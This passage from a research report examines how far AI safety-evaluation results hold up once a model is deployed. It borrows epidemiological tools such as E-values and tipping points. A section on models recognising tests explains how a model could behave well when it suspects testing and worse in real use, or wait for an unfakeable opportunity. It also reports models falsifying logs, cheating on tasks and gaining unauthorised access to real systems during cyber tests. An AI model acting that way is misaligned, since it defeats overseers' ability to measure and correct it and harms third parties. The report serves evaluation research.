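Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The simulation error and the remaining error can also partly cancel, so a forecast may be accurate by luck.

The team suspects the main problem was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind the real product. Tools are harder to simulate because their results depend on files, websites and other things outside the conversation. In a separate trial on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a second language model supplied the tools' responses. At first, another model that tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulation for the real session only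 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it was then, past tool responses and read-only network services. When the same model produced both the simulated and real sessions, their rates of misbehaviour were also similar.

Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's conversations, so the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with much older models. They used 100,000 of these conversations for each new model. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often in 64% of comparisons, which is better than chance but well short of reliable. Old public conversations are a usable substitute when nothing better is available,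 at least for ordinary chat with OpenAI's models.

### Comparing the errors with a margin of ten

The evaluators in the running example can ask what would happen if their test underestimated failure by as much as these forecasts did.

| Error | Factor | Starting from 0.1% | Starting from the upper limit of 0.17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with recent traffic | 1.75 | 0.18% | 0.30% |
| Average with WildChat | 2.44 | 0.24% | 0.41% |
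| Largest from changed conversations | 2.5 | 0.25% | 0.42% |
| Calculator hacking | 21 | 2.1% | 3.6% |

With a tenfold margin, the conclusion survives the 2.5-fold error from changes in users' conversations between these releases, but not the 21-fold error from a test setup that misrepresented how the model used its browser. For a developer with a similar product, checking the test setup against live use may do more for safety than widening the range of prompts.

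The averages include forecasts that were too high as well as too low, so they measure how far off forecasts typically were rather than how much they typically underestimated. They also come from tests that replay real conversations. An evaluation built from invented prompts may be much further from deployment, and these figures do not show how much further.

An error factor of 2.5 from changed conversations is a ratio of failure rates, q/p, so it is comparable to the bounding factor B, which is 10 in the running example, and not to the E-value of 19.5, which describes the two associations of a hidden feature. A feature could produce a ratio of 2.5 only if its bounding factor were at least 2.5. This is possible if the feature is 10 times as common in deployment and triples the failure rate, or if it is 3 times as common and multiplies the rate by 10. If the two associations are equal, each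 must be at least 4.4, which is the figure comparable to 19.5. We cannot tell from the data which combination occurred.

The 2.5 figure also does not limit the largest density ratio, since inputs that never cause failure may have become far more common. The 21-fold error, by contrast, came mostly from the same conversations producing different behaviour, so in the E-value calculation it counts mainly towards c, the factor for concept shift. A value of c above ten overturns the running example even without a hidden feature.

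The evidence also covers a narrow range of change. All four releases were versions of one chat product, over about seven months, and the sample excluded business customers and attached files. Williams and colleagues say their results do not establish robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do. If the next version could send email or make payments, old conversations would contain few requests that used those abilities, and the factor of 2.5 would be little evidence about those requests.

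The team compared weekly figures and found that, for a typical category, rates varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes to OpenAI's instructions to its models may explain some of this. Still, a company that measures q in the first week after release should expect it to change, and the team suggests using the most recent conversations for forecasts.

### Averaging over plausible shifts

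Measured shifts can provide a single number to compare with a tipping point, and they can also be used to describe which shifts are likely. *Bayesian Sensitivity of Causal Inference Estimators under Evidence-Based Priors* (Dhawan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses them in this second way, then averages over the likely shifts instead of searching for the worst one.

Like Thams and colleagues, they object that a worst case may be implausible. They used patients' Reddit posts to compare the effects of two diabetes drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide, on weight. The worst-case search found a population in which many people had high weight and low blood sugar, but in a national health survey, the most common combination among people with diabetes was low weight and low blood sugar. Worst-case searches also become less informative as more features can change. In a simulation with eight yes-or-no features,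 the worst-case score approached its maximum for nearly every large group of features, so it could no longer show which of them mattered.

The Bayesian sensitivity value starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible shifts. For the diabetes study, the prior came from the racial mix of patients in a medical database. A computer draws many shifts from the prior, keeps only those that reverse the conclusion, and averages exp(−KL) over them. The s-value is exp(−KL) for the closest reversing shift alone, so the Bayesian value can never be higher.

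Suppose pasted documents made up 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of prompts in four earlier product launches, and the company considers each of these shares equally likely for the next one. The running example's conclusion reverses at 19.2%, so it would reverse at the 20% and 30% shares. The values of exp(−KL) for those two shares are 0.65 and 0.46, which gives a Bayesian sensitivity value of 0.56, compared with an s-value of 0.67 for pasted documents.

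A lower Bayesian value does not mean that the model is safer. If documents had reached 30% in all four launches, the Bayesian value would fall to 0.46, making the conclusion look sturdier even though reversal would be certain. In the diabetes study, the worst-case value for shifts in patients' weight was 0.52 and the Bayesian value was only 0.14, yet 99% of the shifts drawn from the prior reversed the conclusion. The plausible populations were far from the study's sample, and nearly all of them were on the wrong side of the threshold. Dhawan and colleagues recommend reporting the probability of reversal together with the sensitivity value. The probability is more useful for deciding whether to release a model.

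This approach makes sense when a company has records of many comparable launches and its users are not trying to cause failures. It is harder to defend for hidden features, because nobody has data to build the prior from. Dhawan and colleagues had to choose a prior themselves when they studied unmeasured confounding.

There is little evidence for such a prior so far. Only one of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 was too low by more than a factor of ten, which suggests a 5% chance of overturning the running example. But one case in 20 would be compatible with a true chance of up to 22% even if the 20 categories were independent, and they are not, because they share users, a model and faults in the simulation.

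## Models that recognise a test

Whether an input looks like a test is another hidden feature that evaluators fail to record. Unlike pasted documents, which a model simply handles well or badly, this feature can lead a model to change its behaviour because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The hidden feature here is "this looks like ordinary use", which is far more common in deployment than in most safety tests.

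### Safe tests and dangerous deployments

Some alignment researchers argue that even a very careful test cannot fully imitate deployment. Their argument has four premises:

1. A test of a model that nobody trusts yet must be safe, so evaluators limit what the model can do to the world.
2. A useful deployment gives the model some power to act, and so some power to do harm.
3. A capable enough model can detect this difference.
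4. A model that wants to misbehave will hold back until it detects a real opportunity.

If all four are true, good behaviour in tests is poor evidence about deployment.

Tests are not always safe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to third parties' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. In another test, the UK AI Security Institute enabled internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. A model therefore can't safely assume that its actions in a test have no consequences.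 Still, evaluators are unlikely to make tests dangerous just to make them realistic. The first four cases were accidents, and the institute no longer gives models internet access as standard.

How much extra power a model gains in deployment depends on the product. A chatbot that only writes text can write the same text in a test, and the harm comes later, from what a reader does with it. Evaluators can replay such conversations almost exactly. An agent that can send email, move money or change a company's code gains much more power in deployment, because evaluators have to block or fake those actions in a test.

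The difference also has to appear in something the model can read. If a fake email tool returns the same confirmation as a real one, the model can't use that confirmation to tell them apart. In the coding trial by Williams and colleagues, a model picked out the real session no better than chance once the tool simulator had enough context. However, that model only compared finished sessions. A more capable one could investigate during the session, such as by checking whether system clocks and program logs match.

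Before release, nobody can directly measure whether a new model recognises deployment, because every "deployment" evaluators show it has to be a safe imitation. Evaluators could instead ask trusted experts, helped by AI tools, to tell realistic tests from real working environments. If the experts fail, a model of roughly human ability would probably fail too, but their failure would not be good evidence about a much more capable model.

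The last premise requires a model that consistently hides something. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied OpenAI's o3 during training that aimed only to improve its capabilities. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task's story. Metagaming became more common as training went on, yet the rate of misaligned actions in several alignment tests stayed high. A model hiding bad intentions from its testers would have behaved better. They also found occasional metagaming in real use, but none of the confirmed cases showed awareness of the deployment environment.

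Defenders of the argument can reply that a model doesn't have to recognise deployment reliably. It could wait through a billion sessions for one that no evaluator could have faked. A failure rate can't rule this out, because one disastrous act in a million sessions leaves q far below a 1% threshold. Tipping points are useful for a different danger, which is that a model behaves somewhat worse across all the traffic that doesn't look like a test.

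### How much more often deployment looks real

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are. They used GPT-5.2 responses from real ChatGPT use, simulated deployment and traditional evaluations, which ranged from alignment tests to coding tasks and a mathematics competition. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and classified it as real use or a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of the real ChatGPT conversations.

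The following calculation is new here. At most 1.1% of the test runs looked like ordinary use, compared with 94.62% of production conversations, so the feature is at least 86 times as common in deployment. This is the first association, a. In the running example the failure rate has to rise tenfold, so B is 10. Solving the bounding-factor formula for the second association gives

b = B(a − 1)/(a − B) = 10 × 85/76 = 11.2

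A model that fails about 11 times as often when no test is apparent would therefore overturn the conclusion. At the upper confidence limit of 0.17%, a factor of 6.3 would be enough. The exact factor for the observed rate is 11.8, close to the formula's 11.2 because nearly all deployment has the feature.

An evaluator would get little warning from the test. About 110 of its 10,000 prompts would look like ordinary use. At the tipping point, the model would fail on about 1.05% of those prompts and 0.09% of the rest, so only about one of the ten failures would come from the 110. There is a 31% chance that none would. With so few, an evaluator who read all ten transcripts would see no pattern.

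If the detector labels every test input as a test, the two distributions no longer overlap on this feature and *a* has no finite value. The conclusion then reverses if the model fails on about 1.05% of ordinary-looking inputs. The evaluation contains no such inputs, so it cannot be used to estimate that rate.

### A detector's label and a model's belief

These figures show how well a model can recognise a test when asked to. The detector had the whole conversation, including the tested model's responses, and only had to classify it. The tested model was carrying out a task and may never have assessed whether it was being tested. The detector also seems to have relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Its mistakes on production traffic mostly involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

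Williams and colleagues also used two measures based on the tested model's written reasoning. One counted explicit statements that the model was in an alignment evaluation, and the other counted metagaming. The table shows the first association calculated from each of the three measures, using the alignment tests for the two based on reasoning.

| Sign of recognition | Test runs without it | Production without it | a |
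|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the run a test | 0–1.1% | 94.62% | 86 or more |
| Model reasons about oversight | 24–38% | 99.88% | 2.6–4.2 |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 73–99% | 99.98% | 1.01–1.4 |

The result depends on which measure is used. With either of the measures based on reasoning, a is below 10, so no change in behaviour, however large, could raise the failure rate tenfold, but with the detector's label, an 11-fold change would.

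A model's written reasoning probably understates how often it recognises a test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues translated a model's internal activity into text and found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 treated a situation as an evaluation without saying so (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Forkast, a news outlet, reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found stated awareness of being tested in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. This fall is hard to interpret because the newer model may recognise fewer tests or may mention them less.

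In a test of whether o3 would falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples between late capabilities training and release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or to leave its reasoning about oversight unwritten. Even the reasoning it did write did not always show a definite belief, because the model used words like "evaluation" and "training environment" almost interchangeably.

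A cautious evaluator should use the detector's figure of 86, since it comes closest to what the model could recognise if doing so were useful. But that figure only estimates how recognisable the tests are, and recognition may affect the model's choices in a much smaller share of runs.

### What recognition does to behaviour

The second association is harder to measure, and experiments disagree even about its direction.

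Test prompts can be rewritten to look more like real ones. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) started with 371 role-play prompts that were not written to be realistic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven more conversational versions of each, and a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, chose the version that looked most like deployment. Six models then answered the originals and the chosen rewrites. Deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points on average with the rewrites. They fell by 39 points for Llama 3.3 70B, the model whose internal activity the probe read, and by 3 points for the smallest model, which could be chance. If this result carried over to deployment, the models would be safer in ordinary use, and the original tests would have overstated how often they deceive.

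There are reasons to doubt that. Another version of *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* gives an average fall of only 12 points. Rewriting raised the share of prompts that passed the probe's threshold for looking like deployment from 15% to just 26%. It may also have changed the task. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who spreads rumours about a rival, while in the rewrite, a user asks for advice on how to do it. A model might refuse to give that advice even if it would have played the part, which would reduce deception without any change in awareness.

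A simpler experiment adds a sentence about testing and leaves the task unchanged. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) does this with a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% of runs with it. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The ratio of Fable 5.2's two rates is 4.9, below the 11.8 that the running example requires. With *a* at 86, a factor of 4.9 would raise the failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.45%, or from 0.17% to 0.76%.

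The experiment added one sentence to one task on which the model was known to cheat, and peralice calls the result tentative. The runs without the sentence may also have looked like tests to the model, in which case the true ratio is larger. And the ratio of 34% to 7% may not apply to failures as rare as one in a thousand. But the experiment shows that b can change greatly from one release to the next, so a developer can't assume last year's value still holds.

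A model's belief about the purpose of a test may matter more than whether it recognises the test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models on long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six behaved less safely in the evaluations than in comparable production situations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the purpose of the evaluation. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose and telling it a wrong one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

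*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) similarly distinguishes reasoning that treats a prompt as a test of capabilities from reasoning that treats it as a test of safety. On a set of prompts called FORTRESS, the model Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning mentioned a test of capabilities. This difference may explain part of the disagreement between experiments. Role-play prompts could encourage deception by looking like a test of whether the model can play a part, while an obvious safety test encourages caution.

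*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) offers a related explanation, that models misbehave in some tests because they are trying to meet the researchers' expectations. In the paper, models trained to be more sycophantic, or eager to please, also became better at detecting cues of evaluation.

A third kind of experiment, called steering, adds or removes a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to awareness of being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing this awareness made models do more covert harm and adding it made them do less. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic also found that suppressing awareness increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse. In these experiments the shift to ordinary use makes a model more dangerous,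 whereas Xiong and colleagues found the reverse.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the awareness pattern that steering removes may overlap with the pattern that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Steering could then weaken refusals directly, even if the model's awareness had no influence on them. An increase in harmful behaviour after steering is therefore weaker evidence about b than it appears.

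Developers' reports do not settle how much awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour. *System Card: Claude Sonnet 5* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the model's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, but that awareness has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that this figure gives neither the direction nor the size of the change. An evaluator can't convert the figure into a or b unless Anthropic also reports how often the model misbehaves on the same tasks with and without awareness.

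### Judging the two associations separately

The E-value of 19.5 in the running example describes a feature whose two associations are equal, but the two associations for recognition are far from equal. If a is 86, an 11-fold change in behaviour is roughly enough to overturn the conclusion, so a reader who waits for evidence of a 19.5-fold change will trust it for too long. If a is below 10, even a 1,000-fold change could not overturn it. Evaluators should therefore estimate a first and then report b, the change in behaviour that would reverse the conclusion.

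Making tests more realistic lowers a. The table shows how the required b changes in the running example as more of the test prompts look like ordinary use, assuming that 94.62% of deployment prompts do.

| Test prompts that look ordinary | a | b needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | infinite | 10.5 |
| 1.1% | 86 | 11.8 |
| 5% | 19 | 21 |
| 8% | 12 | 63 |
| 10% | 9.5 | impossible |

If at least about 950 of the 10,000 prompts look ordinary, a model that failed often enough on such prompts to reach the threshold in deployment would have failed more than ten times in the test. Allowing for sampling error raises the requirement to about 1,600 prompts. These prompts must look ordinary to the tested model, so if it recognises half of them as tests, the evaluators need twice as many. The calculation also assumes that the model fails equally often on ordinary-looking inputs in the test and in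 deployment. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that "looks ordinary" may be too coarse a category for this to hold, because a model can behave differently on two prompts that both look like tests if they seem to have different purposes.

Simulated deployment goes much further than 10%. On all three of Williams and colleagues' measures, the rate of recognition in simulated deployment was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in production. At worst, the detector would label 14% of simulated conversations as tests, so 86% would look ordinary and *a* would be about 1.1. Recognition alone could then raise a failure rate of 0.1% to only 0.11%. Developers without production data can still reduce recognition somewhat. Anthropic rewrote implausible scenarios and added a realism classifier for version 2.0 of Petri, its tool for automated alignment tests, and both changes reduced models' awareness of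 being tested in a trial with 10 models.

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists two other remedies: limiting what models learn about evaluations during training and suppressing awareness during the test. Both could lower a, although suppression by steering may change the behaviour evaluators want to measure. Developers can also try to lower b by training a model to act the same way whether or not it recognises a test. Checking that this worked is difficult because it requires a condition in which the model does not suspect a test.

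Telling a model that it is in deployment may not convince it that it is not being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to print a marker whenever it perceives a test. Telling this model in its instructions that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also evaluate a model that is already in use.

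*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. This is reasonable when nobody can estimate b and the tests are easy to recognise. If the tests are realistic, an evaluator may not need to know b, and a developer with production traffic can check how realistic they are before releasing the next model.

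## Who uses these tools, and how well

Tipping points improve decisions only if evaluators report them honestly and change their minds when the margin is small. Epidemiologists have had the bounding factor since 2015 and the E-value since 2017, and several teams have surveyed how researchers use them. AI evaluators who adopt these methods can expect to make many of the same mistakes as epidemiologists.

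### E-values in published papers

*Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) reviewed papers published by the end of 2018 that cited one of the two original E-value papers and calculated E-values for their own data. It found 87 such papers, containing 516 E-values in total. Only 14 papers concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main findings, and only seven of those named a confounder that might be responsible.

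The authors' judgements had almost nothing to do with the size of their E-values.

| Authors' view of confounding | Number of E-values | Median E-value |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to affect the result | 43 | 1.88 |
| Unlikely to affect the result | 348 | 1.82 |
| No comment | 125 | 2.02 |

The median E-value is slightly lower in the second row (1.82) than in the first (1.88). If authors had relied on E-values to dismiss confounding, it should have been higher. Both medians are also modest, corresponding to risk ratios of about 1.25 and about 1.28 respectively.

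Only 19 of the 87 papers compared their E-values with the confounders expected in their field. An E-value of 1.8 may be reassuring where the known confounders are weak, but the other 68 papers gave readers no way to judge whether 1.8 was large.

In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur looked at the E-values for the confidence limits instead. The median was 1.49 where authors thought confounding unlikely to matter and 1.28 where they thought it likely. The difference is in the expected direction, though Blum and colleagues had not tested whether it was more than chance. VanderWeele and Mathur were troubled that at least a quarter of the papers that dismissed confounding had confidence intervals that included no effect, which makes the E-value for the confidence limit 1.

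They suspect that many of these authors calculated an E-value only for the estimate, as 33 of the 87 papers did. An evaluator who did the same in the running example would report 19.5 and leave out 11.2, the E-value that allows for sampling error.

There is some evidence that researchers report E-values selectively. VanderWeele and Mathur note that the confidence-limit E-values in these papers were somewhat larger than those another team had calculated across whole fields of research, whether or not the original studies had reported E-values. They expect selective reporting to be widespread until journals require some form of sensitivity analysis.

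A second comparison gives evidence against selective reporting. Blum and colleagues matched 69 of the papers with others from the same journal and issue that had no E-values, and found effects of similar size in both groups. If researchers calculated E-values only for large effects, the papers with E-values would have shown larger effects. The two findings are compatible if researchers with larger, more precise studies are more likely to report E-values, because precision raises the E-value for the confidence limit without changing the estimate. Selective reporting therefore looks plausible, but nobody has shown how common it is.

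Of the 69 matched papers without E-values, 52 did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all, so they were hardly a better example. An E-value at least gives readers a number to dispute, but 44 of the 69 papers that reported one stated that confounding was unlikely to affect their conclusions.

### Other kinds of bias analysis

E-values are one method of quantitative bias analysis, which estimates the direction and size of a study's errors. Surveys of such analyses show that researchers acknowledge hidden bias far more often than they measure it.

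Latour, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Sensitivity Analyses to Assess Uncontrolled Confounding from Unmeasured Variables*, reviewed 158 studies that compared patients on one drug with patients on another. Of these studies, 93% mentioned possible unmeasured confounding, but only 53% analysed it. The most common analysis was the E-value in medical journals (21% of articles) and restriction in epidemiology journals (22%). Restriction means repeating the analysis among people who share some recorded trait. Rosenbaum bounds were not the most common analysis in either group, although *Unmeasured confounding in nonrandomized studies* lists Rosenbaum's approach among the available methods.

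The nearest medical parallel to deployment shift is the externally controlled trial. Researchers give everyone in the trial the new treatment and compare them with patients from another source, such as old hospital records. The two groups can differ in ways nobody recorded, just as test prompts differ from live ones. In *Design, Conduct, and Analysis of Externally Controlled Trials*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) examined 180 such trials published between 2010 and 2023. Only 32 included a sensitivity analysis of the main outcome, and only two included a quantitative bias analysis, neither with a clearly specified method.

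Many of the researchers had also skipped the easier step of adjusting for recorded traits. In 71 trials they reported that the two groups differed on such traits, and in 56 of those they adjusted for none of the differences. Allowing for hidden traits means little if researchers haven't first done this. Sensitivity analyses were also uncommon in the top quarter of journals, where 19% of trials included one, against 16% elsewhere, a gap that could easily be chance.

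Researchers who run a bias analysis often leave their conclusions unchanged. *A systematic review of quantitative bias analysis applied to epidemiological research* (Petersen, Ranker and colleagues, 2021) collected 238 studies with such analyses from 2006 to 2019. A quarter of them included a tipping-point analysis, which calculates how much bias would reduce the estimate to no effect. Only 17% dealt with selection bias, the kind closest to deployment shift, while 57% dealt with misclassified data and 40% with unmeasured confounders.

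In 60% of the analyses, correcting for bias changed the estimate by more than 10%, yet 63% of the investigators kept their original interpretation. That may have been reasonable, because a risk ratio that falls from 2.0 to 1.7 has changed by 15% but still indicates harm.

*Evaluating the agreement between sensitivity and primary analyses in observational studies* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence of neglect. The team reviewed 256 studies of drug effects based on routine medical records, and counted any repeat of the main analysis with a different definition, design or statistical model as a sensitivity analysis. In 131 studies, the researchers ran such analyses and reported the results clearly. In 71 of these, at least one result differed significantly from the main one, and the effect sizes differed by 24% on average. The researchers discussed what the discrepancy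 might mean in only nine of the 71 studies. In the rest, they either wrote that it made no difference or did not mention it.

Studies with three or more sensitivity analyses were more likely to contain a conflicting result, partly because each extra analysis is another chance to find one. This gives an author who wants consistent results a reason to stop at one or two. A safety team faces the same temptation when it decides how many hidden features to investigate.

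### What journals and regulators ask for

VanderWeele and Mathur recommend that researchers who report an E-value give it for the confidence limit as well as the estimate, name the confounders they are worried about, and compare the E-value with measured associations. Only 34 of the 87 papers named a specific confounder that the researchers had not accounted for. In some of the other 53, the researchers may have adjusted for every known risk factor, in which case VanderWeele and Mathur want them to say so.

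For the comparison, they suggest a supplementary table showing how strongly each recorded trait is associated with the outcome. A study with many outcomes could list the three strongest associations for each. They admit the figures are imperfect guides, because an association depends on the population and on the other variables the researchers adjusted for.

According to *How to report E-values for meta-analyses*, the GRADE Working Group, which grades medical evidence, proposed a more formal version of this comparison in 2021. Reviewers would compare the E-value of a pooled result with a measured "reference confounder". This would help readers who don't know whether an E-value of 2 is large. But the comparison depends heavily on the choice of reference, and an author who picks a weak confounder will make almost any result look robust.

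A simpler remedy for selective reporting is to calculate an E-value for every result. The researchers behind the Global Flourishing Study, which surveys people in repeated waves, do this for each association they report between an earlier trait and a later outcome (*Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study*). But *The E-Value in Regression* (2026), an article for psychiatrists, describes E-values as "surprisingly" uncommon and urges editors to request them and readers to calculate their own.

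Drug regulators have begun to suggest quantitative bias analysis but do not require it. ICH, the body that sets common standards for drug regulation, has issued a guideline, M14, on safety studies that use data from ordinary medical care. In it, ICH advises that a plan for quantitative bias analysis "may be useful". M14 is the first harmonised guidance for such studies, according to the European Medicines Agency's notice *ICH M14 guideline published* (2025). The US Food and Drug Administration has since published its own final version, which discusses bias analysis at greater length than the 2024 draft, according to The Evidence Base's *ICH M14 implementation advances*.

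The agencies that decide which treatments the health system will fund in the UK and Canada recommend bias analysis in submissions that rely on non-randomised data, but their guidelines do not give an overview of the methods (*Current Trends in Quantitative Bias Analysis for Unmeasured Confounders*).

It is too early to tell whether M14 will change anything. The studies that Latour, Liu, Xu and their colleagues surveyed all appeared before its final version. Their results show how researchers behaved when sensitivity analysis was mostly voluntary, as it is in AI evaluation.

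### E-values and shift analysis in AI research

At least one AI study has used E-values. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten language models questions such as which of two rivers is longer. A model's answer might depend on its knowledge of the rivers, but also on shortcut cues such as which river is named first, which is more famous, or whose name tends to appear near words like "longest". For each cue, the team compared the model's accuracy when the cue pointed to the right answer and when it pointed to the wrong one. They balanced the questions so that the recorded cues varied independently, then used E-values to allow for cues they had not recorded.

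The E-values were highest for order of mention. They reached 3.28 for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that was almost twice as likely to answer correctly when the larger item was in the position the model tended to choose. They were only about 1.1 to 1.6 for fame and for association with words like "longest".

The high E-values are for the effect of order, where hidden confounding is already unlikely. The team asked about every pair in both orders, so a hidden property of the pair, such as a huge difference in length, could hardly be more common in one order than in the other. Nobody can assign fame in the same way. Questions about famous rivers may be easier for several other reasons, and a hidden cue of modest strength could explain that result. The team does not name any such cue when discussing E-values. Most of the 87 papers that Blum and colleagues surveyed likewise named no specific confounder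 that they had failed to account for.

Comparing these E-values between models would also be a mistake. Lehmann and colleagues warn that the underlying ratios depend on how accurate a model is without the cue. If a cue raises accuracy from 40% to 60%, the ratio is 1.5 and the E-value is 2.4. The same 20-point gain from 80% to 100% gives a ratio of 1.25 and an E-value of 1.8.

The team also used E-values in their original sense, to test whether a cue influences a model's answers. They did not estimate how far users' questions could differ from the test before a conclusion about safety failed. Two studies from earlier sections come closer to doing so. Subbaswamy and colleagues used a worst-case search to predict how a sepsis model would perform at a second hospital, and Williams and colleagues at OpenAI directly measured the gap between forecast and observed misbehaviour.

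Human uplift studies test whether access to an AI system makes people better at a task. Of all AI evaluations, they most resemble medical trials. Some test whether a model would help an attacker. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such studies. The experts described participants who differ from the people the study is meant to represent, and users whose skill with AI keeps changing, both of which are forms of deployment shift.

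The interviews covered 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants. Suppose that in a study of that size, 55 people get access to a model and none of them completes a dangerous task. The upper confidence limit on their success rate is 5.3%. If the developer's threshold is 10%, Γ at the tipping point is only about 2. A hidden trait such as laboratory experience could then overturn the conclusion if it doubles the odds of being a real attacker rather than a study participant.

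### Obstacles for AI developers

Medical researchers usually don't have to choose a threshold, because they are asking whether the true risk ratio could be 1. AI developers have to choose one. Paskov and colleagues note that developers commit to risk thresholds in their voluntary safety frameworks. However, a threshold yields a tipping point only if it specifies a rate that an evaluation can measure, and a conclusion such as "the risk is low" doesn't specify a failure rate at which it would become false.

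An evaluator without a threshold can still publish the worst possible failure rate for a range of shifts and let readers apply their own thresholds. In the running example, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.17% before any shift. After a shift, the rate could be at most 0.34% if no kind of input became more than twice as common, 0.85% at five times and 1.7% at ten times. For a reader who would tolerate only 0.5%, the conclusion could fail if some inputs became more than about three times as common.

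Privacy is a better excuse for omitting the comparison with real use than for omitting the tipping point. The simplest tipping points need only the test result and the threshold, so a company can calculate them without looking at any conversations. Judging whether ten is a comfortable margin requires traffic data, but even then a company could report that long conversations are 1.8 times as common in use as in the test without publishing the conversations themselves.

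There is even more secrecy about methods. Because of security or commercial concerns, researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 uplift studies. Published studies often leave out important details. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts, but only one of the 16 who took part worked for an AI company, which Paskov and colleagues attribute to limits on what companies let staff disclose. Such limits can explain why outsiders see few numbers, but a company could still calculate a tipping point for its own decision or show it to a reviewer under a confidentiality agreement.

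Incentives are probably a bigger problem. A developer who wants to release a model already has a favourable result, and reporting a tipping point can only qualify it. Medical researchers face a milder version of this pressure, and few who calculated E-values conceded that confounding threatened a main finding.

Developers could report a tipping point under existing rules. According to Paskov and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires evaluations of frontier models, and laws in New York and California require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. Mukundan and colleagues write that, for high-risk systems, the EU Act also covers testing, robustness and the assumptions behind the data. They add that the voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards agency, asks developers to demonstrate validity before deployment. Its companion playbook recommends documenting assumptions and responding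 when people use a system outside the conditions in which it was validated. In their account, none of these provisions specifies how much shift a conclusion must withstand. A developer could use a tipping point to document that assumption as a number.

### What a usable report would contain

The table shows a possible report for the running example, adjusted for the known rise in long conversations. It is proposed here, based on the mistakes in the medical record. The decision rule in the last row is invented, like the rest of the example.

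| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the chat product as tested, this model gives unsafe responses less than 1% of the time |
| Threshold | 1% of responses, fixed before the test |
| Test result | 10 failures in 10,000; adjusted upper limit 0.29% |
| Shift measure | Largest density ratio among inputs that look alike on recorded features |
| Tipping point | 3.4, from the upper limit |
| Named hidden features | Pasted documents; whether a prompt looks like a test |
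| Measured comparison | Long conversations are 1.8 times as common in use as in the test |
| Untested cases | The conclusion fails if 0.71% of traffic is new and the model always fails on it |
| Decision rule | If the tipping point is below 5, release only to existing customers |

A company that reported only its observed failure rate would claim a tenfold margin. The margin here is 3.4-fold because the report accounts for sampling error and the conversations users are known to have.

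The threshold has to be set before the test, because a developer who sees the results first can choose one that the model passes comfortably. Similarly, evaluators who pick the reference feature for the measured comparison after the test can choose one that hardly changed. Naming the feature in advance, or reporting the comparison for every recorded feature, prevents this.

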